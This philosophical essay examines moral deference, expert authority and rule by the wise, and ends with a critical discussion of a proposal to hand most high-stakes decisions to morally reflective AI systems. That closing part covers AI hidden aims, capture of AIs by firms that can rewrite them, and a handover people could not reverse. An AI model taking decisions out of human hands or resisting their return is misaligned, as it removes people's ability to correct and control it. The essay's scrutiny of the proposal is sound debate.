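It often makes sense to accept someone's moral verdict because they know more of the facts. McGrath gives the example of a history lecturer who tells students which Nazi was the worst. The students can believe him because he knows more about what each man did, even if his moral judgement is no better than theirs. McGrath calls this impure moral deference. Pure moral deference means accepting a verdict because the other person is better at moral judgement itself.

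A councillor who accepts an economist's opinion that the lorry scheme is bad for the town may be deferring in the impure way, relying on the economist only for the facts, provided they agree on how much weight to give a pound gained or lost by people on Canal Street. If they don't agree, she is also accepting the economist's values. Economic competence can justify deference about the facts much more easily than deference about values.

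Deferring can also make sense when your own judgement is temporarily unreliable. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes a teacher so annoyed by a disruptive student that he asks a colleague to suggest a grade for the student's paper. A councillor who lives beside the proposed road might likewise ask someone from another town what would be fair.

### Knowing without understanding

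Many philosophers distrust pure moral deference even when the adviser is reliable. McGrath imagines a man who thinks using animals for food is fine but becomes a vegetarian because his wife tells him it is wrong. He knows as much about farming as she does, and the only reason he can give for not eating meat is that his wife told him not to. This seems strange, although it would not seem strange for him to turn left because she has a better sense of direction.

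Alison Hills argued in 2009 that such people lack moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain the reasons and apply them to new cases. A councillor who votes to give the clinic two thirds of the money only because her adviser said so won't know what to do if building costs rise by a fifth. Hills also thinks that people deserve full moral credit for doing the right thing only if they act for the reasons that make it right, and that pure deference keeps them from doing so.

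David Enoch answered in 2014 that insisting on your own moral judgement can put your moral achievement ahead of other people's safety. Suppose you are deciding whether to support a war, and you know that a friend is right about such questions 80% of the time while you are right 60% of the time. If you rely on your own judgement, you double the risk of supporting a wrong war or opposing a justified one, from 20% to 40%. The people who would suffer for your mistake have good reason to object. Paulina Sliwa has also defended relying on moral testimony, pointing out that good people often ask for moral advice because they want to do what is right.

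Enoch seems right that when a lot is at stake for other people, you can follow your friend's verdict now and work out the reasons later. But his argument applies only when you have grounds for thinking your friend is more reliable than you, so the credentials problem limits how often anyone can use it.

### Advice that helps people think

People can also learn from an adviser without deferring. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai give an example in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*. Rahij notices that it has started to rain while he and Sonja are deciding whether to go for a walk. If he tells her it is raining and she takes his word for it, she defers to him. If he points at the window, she sees the rain for herself. The paper calls this second way of learning "inspiration", and it can work even if the speaker is unreliable or insincere. In another example, Rahij jokes that Sonja has got her statistics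 wrong, which prompts her to notice a real mistake.

Using advice this way avoids much of the credentials problem. If the executive remarks that nobody has asked the night-shift nurses what they need, the councillor can see that this matters without deciding whether the executive is a good moral judge. But an adviser can still mislead by choosing what to mention. An adviser who described only the clinic's most sympathetic patients could lead the councillor to a conclusion she would reject if she had also met the commuters.

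The distinction affects how people should use AI advisers. Landes and colleagues worry that a system that gives verdicts without reasons would weaken people's moral skills, much as relying on satellite navigation weakens their ability to find their own way. They prefer systems that question users as Socrates did. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* objects more strongly, drawing on Smith to argue that we have to imagine the impartial spectator ourselves, and that we don't do so when we ask a chatbot for the verdict. But the essay also says that we develop the spectator through our relationships with other people. A chatbot that asked the councillor how the budget would look to a patient on the waiting list might help her imagine that view.

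### Trust in AI moral advice

In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" column for the *New York Times*. On average, they rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

These ratings show that the advice was persuasive, but not that it was more accurate, because the raters had the same difficulty as the councillor. They could only compare each answer with their own moral views, so an adviser who told people what they wanted to hear would probably do well in such a study.

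Simon Myers and Jim Everett found much less trust in AI moral advice in four experiments with about 2,600 people, also published in 2025. Participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, and they were especially wary of advisers of either kind who gave utilitarian advice. Even people who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser. These results may differ from Dillion's because Myers and Everett told people which advisers were machines.

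People may have good reasons to distrust a utilitarian adviser. A patient, for example, might worry that the adviser would sacrifice him to save more people. But distrust is no better a measure of an adviser's accuracy than high ratings are, because if utilitarianism is true, many of these participants distrusted the adviser who was right.

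## Does judging better give anyone the right to decide for others?

Suppose the councillor does find someone who judges moral questions better than the council. She would have good reason to believe that person's verdict on the road and the clinic. But it would take a further argument to show that the person also has practical authority, which would give the council and the residents a duty to follow the verdict even where they disagreed with it.

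### Philosophers, bankers and extra votes

In the *Republic*, Plato compared democracy to a ship whose crew know nothing about navigation but fight over the helm and call the one true navigator a useless stargazer. He wanted philosophers to govern after ten years of mathematics, five of philosophical argument and fifteen in lesser public posts, and he forbade them to own gold or silver. He would have barred the executive from governing, because he thought it ruinous for a city when someone suited to making money grows proud of his wealth and pushes his way into a higher class.

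Renford Bambrough replied in 1956 that a navigator knows how to reach a port, but someone else chooses the port. Plato would answer that his philosophers also know which port is best, but this answer doesn't support rulers who know only how to achieve a goal they are given.

Mill had more respect for business. In 1859 he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, perhaps three for a foreman, three or four for a manufacturer or trader, and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. Two years later he explained that a banker or merchant is probably more intelligent than a tradesman because he manages larger and more complicated interests. To earn the extra votes, a person had to do the job successfully, not just hold it. So Mill would have accepted the executive's record as evidence that she deserved extra votes, though he objected to giving extra votes for wealth itself.

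But Mill didn't expect employers to be impartial. He wanted employers and labourers to have roughly equal weight in Parliament, so that neither side could win without persuading the fair-minded people on the other. He also insisted that voters with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else. Under his scheme, the executive's three or four votes would count towards the decision about the clinic, but she couldn't decide alone.

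Jason Brennan starts from how voters affect other people. If a jury ignores the evidence and convicts out of prejudice, the defendant can complain that incompetent people have taken away his liberty. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan argues that citizens have the same complaint against an incompetent electorate, and that in most cases only sufficiently competent people should vote. He denies that this entitles experts to rule. In the passage that Bet On It quotes, he calls it a fallacy to think that expertise is a sufficient reason for holding power over others. His argument requires only that incompetence can disqualify someone from holding that power.

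That claim is much easier to defend, but it gives the executive less support. She would pass a test of political knowledge, but so would thousands of other residents, and a test that only excludes people gives no reason to put one particular person who passes in charge. The test would also have to measure the right thing. Someone might know exactly how the council raises its money and still not care about the clinic's patients.

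### Raz's service conception

On Joseph Raz's account, knowing better can create a duty to obey. As Owens explains in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, you may be more likely to do what you already ought to do if you let someone else decide for you. Raz called this the service conception of authority because it justifies authority by what it does for the people who obey. Its central condition is the normal justification thesis, which McBride (2011) examines in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. According to this thesis, someone normally has authority over you if you would comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by treating her directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons yourself.

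Suppose an old bridge has a weight limit. Lorry drivers who judge by eye whether the bridge will hold them are wrong once in every 50 crossings, while the engineer who set the limit is wrong once in 5,000. The drivers already have strong reasons to avoid a collapse, and they will act on those reasons better if they obey the sign. They should also let the sign replace their own judgement instead of treating it as one more consideration, because a driver who obeyed only when he agreed with the limit would make the same mistakes as before.

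Raz added two conditions. First, getting the right answer must matter more than deciding for yourself, which is true of building bridges but probably not of choosing a husband. Second, people must be able to know that the authority meets the conditions. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani takes this to mean that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether it does, and doubts that the service conception can satisfy this requirement.

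On this account, expertise in a subject supports authority only on that subject, and only over people who know less about it. Raz pointed out that a government may have authority over most people on drug safety but none over an expert pharmacologist, who would do worse by obeying. In the budget case, builders who finish sooner when they follow the executive's schedule have reason to treat it as binding. The engineer has no such reason to obey the executive about the bridge, and the clinic's nurses have none to obey her about infections. Nobody has shown that residents would weigh journey time against deaths more accurately by obeying her, so on Raz's theory she has no authority over how to split the £40 million.

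Even a manager's authority has limits of this kind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's order may override an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but the manager may have no authority to override a refusal on the grounds that the task is dangerous or immoral. The orders the executive gave for thirty years settled questions of efficiency.

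*Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (Darwall 2011) objects that Raz gives the wrong kind of reason for authority. Suppose you would save more sensibly for retirement if you treated a financial expert's advice as a command. You would be foolish to ignore her, but it seems she would have no right to demand that you save, or to hold you to account if you spent the money on a boat. This is a good objection to the inference from "you would do better by obeying" to "she may give you orders". It is weaker where other people's lives are at stake, as on the bridge, because those people can certainly demand that a driver take care.

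### Finding the right expert

Viehoff accepts something close to Raz's account but argues that it doesn't justify giving experts authority to govern a country. A person can't make up for his poor judgement by obeying experts if he is no better at recognising them than at answering the original question.

Suppose a resident is right about public spending 60% of the time. Two people offer to decide for him. One is right 80% of the time and the other 40%, and both are very confident. If he can't tell which is which and picks one to obey, he will still be right 60% of the time on average, so he gains nothing. If he can pick the better one three times out of four, he will be right 70% of the time, which is better than he would do by deciding for himself.

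Because of the credentials problem, most residents are probably closer to the first position on moral questions. Viehoff adds that in a society where people hold very different views, those who do have reason to obey an expert will often have reason to obey different experts. A utilitarian economist might have authority over some residents and a priest over others, but neither would have authority over the whole town, as a ruler must. Voters can still treat a candidate's knowledge as a reason to elect her, since her authority would then come from the office.

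### Who has to accept the ruler?

Estlund's objection would apply even if everyone who looked carefully could find the expert. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he considers the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. Under that principle, Catholics would have the right to rule if Catholicism were true, and could impose their laws on people who had reasonable doubts about it. Estlund thinks this is plainly wrong, and that the argument is no better if we replace "Catholics" with "economists".

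Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, proposes instead that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. He doesn't require everyone's agreement, because a racist who wants to rule other races shouldn't have a veto over equal rights. Crazy or vicious views are disqualified, but many mistaken views remain qualified. Residents who doubt that the executive is a good judge of clinics are neither crazy nor vicious, so by this test, even if she does judge better, that doesn't entitle her to rule them.

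Estlund also cares whether decisions are good. If only fairness mattered, he says, we could replace elections with a coin toss, which would give everybody an equal chance and cost much less. He thinks we want a procedure that does better than chance, and he compares democracy with trial by jury. A jailer must not release a prisoner because he privately thinks the jury was wrong, but he would have little reason to respect verdicts that courts reached at random. On this view, democratic decisions bind people because they come from a procedure that tends to get things right and is acceptable to all qualified points of view. A wiser ruler might get more things right, but her authority would depend on a comparison of her wisdom with other people's, which they could reasonably dispute.

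Estlund also argues that highly educated people, or people trained in economics, may share some background that distorts their moral judgement. His opponent Bryan Caplan had adjusted his research for race, class, gender and religion, but Estlund replies that people learned to check for those factors only over time, and that there may be others nobody has thought of yet.

It is hard to decide which views count as qualified. If we may ignore racists' views because they are badly wrong about equality, an expert could ask why we may not also ignore the views of people who are badly wrong about hospital budgets. Estlund admits that the boundary needs more work, and Viehoff reports doubts about whether it can be drawn in a principled way and whether it would exclude every form of rule by experts. Brennan concedes that his own proposal seems to fail Estlund's test, but argues that universal suffrage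 is even more unjust.

Instrumentalists reject the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that an authority's legitimacy depends on how far it leads people to fulfil duties they already had. Richard Arneson, who defends this view, argues that nobody has a basic right to power over other people, so a voter's share of power must be justified by its results, just as a king's must. This reply is persuasive when a bad decision harms people who had no say in it. If the council's method of deciding led to ten more deaths a year than the executive's, the dead patients' families might not care that every resident could reasonably accept the method. But an instrumentalist still has to show that giving someone power will produce better results, which is harder than showing that she would choose better this year.

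### What a utilitarian has to count

A utilitarian judges both who should rule and what the ruler should do by the results. Those results include the ruler's mistakes, the temptation to abuse her position, residents' loss of trust in decisions they can't influence, and the difficulty of removing her if she rules badly.

Suppose the council's decisions produce 100 units of welfare a year and the executive's would produce 110. At the start of each year there is a 2% chance that she permanently starts making bad decisions, perhaps because of illness, flattery or corruption, and from then on her decisions produce no welfare. The town is choosing an arrangement that will last 20 years.

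| Arrangement | Expected welfare over 20 years |
|---|---|
| The council decides throughout | 2,000 |
| The executive decides, and nobody can remove her | About 1,790 |
| The executive decides, but the council takes over after one bad year | About 2,130 |

She is the better judge in every year until she goes wrong. Yet giving her permanent power is the worst option, because the town can expect about 16 good years and nearly four bad ones. To break even she would have to produce about 123 units in each good year. If the town can dismiss her, appointing her is the best of the three. (The figures are invented, and a corrupt council that nobody could remove would change the comparison.)

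Mill thought that even a ruler who never went wrong would do harm. He imagined a person of superhuman mental energy managing all the affairs of a passive people, and asked what sort of human beings they would become. People who never make important decisions lose the habit of thinking about them. A ruler also depends on the people she governs for information. Commuters and patients know how a late bus or a cancelled appointment affects them, and they may stop telling anyone if speaking up makes no difference.

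### Government House

A utilitarian who accepted all this might still be tempted to rule in secret. A standard of rightness need not be the procedure people use to decide, so it might do more good if most people believed in simple rules while a few knew when to break them. Sidgwick took this idea further than most utilitarians have wanted to, concluding in *The Methods of Ethics* that an act may be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly. He saw that this doctrine would do harm if it became popular, so he added that it seems best to keep the doctrine secret too. Philosophers call this esoteric morality.

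Bernard Williams criticized what he called "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residence of a colonial governor. In this arrangement, an elite runs other people's lives for reasons it doesn't reveal, while those people follow rules that the elite regards as useful fictions. Rawls likewise wanted everybody to be able to know and publicly accept their society's principles of justice.

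Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in 2010, arguing that if an act does the most good only when nobody knows about it, a consequentialist should accept that it is right. A consistent utilitarian could hardly disagree. The defence doesn't require a permanent ruling class, since anyone might face such a case.

But in practice, secrecy removes one of the main protections against mistakes. Suppose the executive decides that closing a small ward would save lives overall, and tells residents that its roof is unsafe. If she had given her real reason, a nurse might have told her that many of the ward's patients can't get to the other hospital. Instead people argue about the roof, and if they later discover that it was sound, they will doubt her next warning too. So a utilitarian has strong reasons to want public officials to explain themselves, and to distrust an official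 who thinks her case is an exception. Williams's supporters will reply that the residents had a right to the truth whether or not the nurse knew anything useful, which a utilitarian can't accept.

### Handing over to machines

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, provided they think carefully about morality and change their values when they find good arguments for doing so. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of the utilitarian blogger Matthew Adelstein, and the research organisation Forethought published the essay in June 2026.

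One of his reasons is that developers can deliberately build virtues such as honesty and compassion into a machine, whereas evolution produced human beings without any moral aims. Another is intelligence, which future governments may need for sharing out resources in space without wasting them in a race, or for stopping small groups from using weapons that could destroy a civilisation. The last is that technology may change too fast for people to keep up.

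He wants the AIs to reflect because he expects that people today are making serious moral mistakes, as nearly every past society did. He thinks we ignore the suffering of wild animals, for example, and fears that we will ignore conscious computer programs too. He guesses that a future shaped by a compromise between reasonable moral views would be worth less than a tenth of the best possible one, and that a future nobody steered would be worth less than a tenth of that, or under 1% of the best. He offers no measurements to support these guesses, and someone who thought the compromise would achieve half of what is possible would have much less reason to take risks for the rest.

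He also sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

- There is strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims.
- They are good at philosophy and want to find moral truths.
- They remain willing to revise their values.
- Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they will make, and vastly superior to people before they make most of them.
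- They have done well at lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and people have spent a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with them.

The company test gives economic competence a limited role. An AI that bankrupted a small business shouldn't govern a continent, and running a firm would show whether it could carry out a plan over several years. But we would learn little about whether it met the second condition. A test that rewarded only profit might even favour machines that treated staff and customers badly whenever they could get away with it. A better test would also examine what the AI did when honesty cost the firm money.

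Bentham's Bulldog wouldn't accept profit as a qualification to rule. He worries about "amoral profit-maximizing AIs" taking control of most of the world's resources, and says his argument doesn't count against limiting the power of such systems in private firms.

He gives two different grounds for AI authority. The first is better judgement. He says that letting people veto a wise AI would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. He also suggests giving political rights to digital minds, meaning computer programs with experiences and interests of their own, which would win most votes if they greatly outnumbered people. This second argument would give a vote to foolish digital minds as well as wise ones, so it doesn't support the view that competence confers authority. The chess comparison assumes that we know who is better. In chess we do, because Carlsen has thousands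 of recorded games and everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

### Replies and safeguards

Bentham's Bulldog recognises this difficulty in a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, where he grants that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable but thinks there is a reasonable chance of building AIs that are good at philosophy. When Fin Moorhouse interviewed him for Forethought's podcast, they discussed training AIs with different approaches to evidence and seeing whether they converge. Moorhouse was sceptical that AIs could judge their own philosophical progress as well as the plan requires. Agreement between several systems would be better evidence if they had learned from different material, since otherwise they might agree only because they share the same mistakes.

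One reader of Forethought's newsletter doubts that the information an AI would need about everyone's values exists at all. The reader voted for Brexit and complains that people keep giving wrong explanations for that vote. This is a serious problem for the fallback plan, in which the AIs find a compromise between human values if there are no moral truths to discover. Even with perfect information, the AIs would have to decide how much weight to give each person's values.

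The most worrying objection is that someone could capture the AIs. Companies and states can rewrite AI systems, which gives them far more control than anyone has over a human official. One reader argued that whoever held that control after a handover could seize every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog answered that he supports a handover only to virtuous AIs, and that AIs under a corporation's sway wouldn't be virtuous. The reader replied that a company could make its AI virtuous, wait for governments to hand over power, and then change it. This reply seems right, because an AI that is virtuous at the handover can still be rewritten afterwards. The essay proposes some safeguards, including regulation of new AIs, an international project to build them, and a requirement that models from rival companies agree on a plan, but these would have to keep working for as long as the AIs were in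 charge.

Other critics worry more about what good machines would do to us than about bad machines. Years before the essay, Price and Vold imagined an AI that allocated health resources more fairly and efficiently than people can. Patients and taxpayers would gain, but senior doctors would lose some discretion. They asked whether people would want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo". Bentham's Bulldog thinks the value of democratic participation may lie only in its results, and notes that few people object to keeping children from voting. He also proposes leaving people in control of the solar system while AIs decide what happens further away. If people freely agreed to this, the AIs' authority would rest partly on consent, as a surgeon's does, and Estlund would have less to object to.

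The essay is least convincing on whether a handover could be reversed. Bentham's Bulldog asks why leaving power with people should be any safer than giving it to AIs, since either could later hand it to the other. But people who keep power can still hand it over next year, whereas people who have given it to vastly more capable machines can take it back only if the machines let them, like the town that couldn't dismiss its executive. He recommends that an early handover include a legal process for people to retake control. To use it, people would need to have kept some practice at governing, and few would have any after a generation in which machines had made every important decision.
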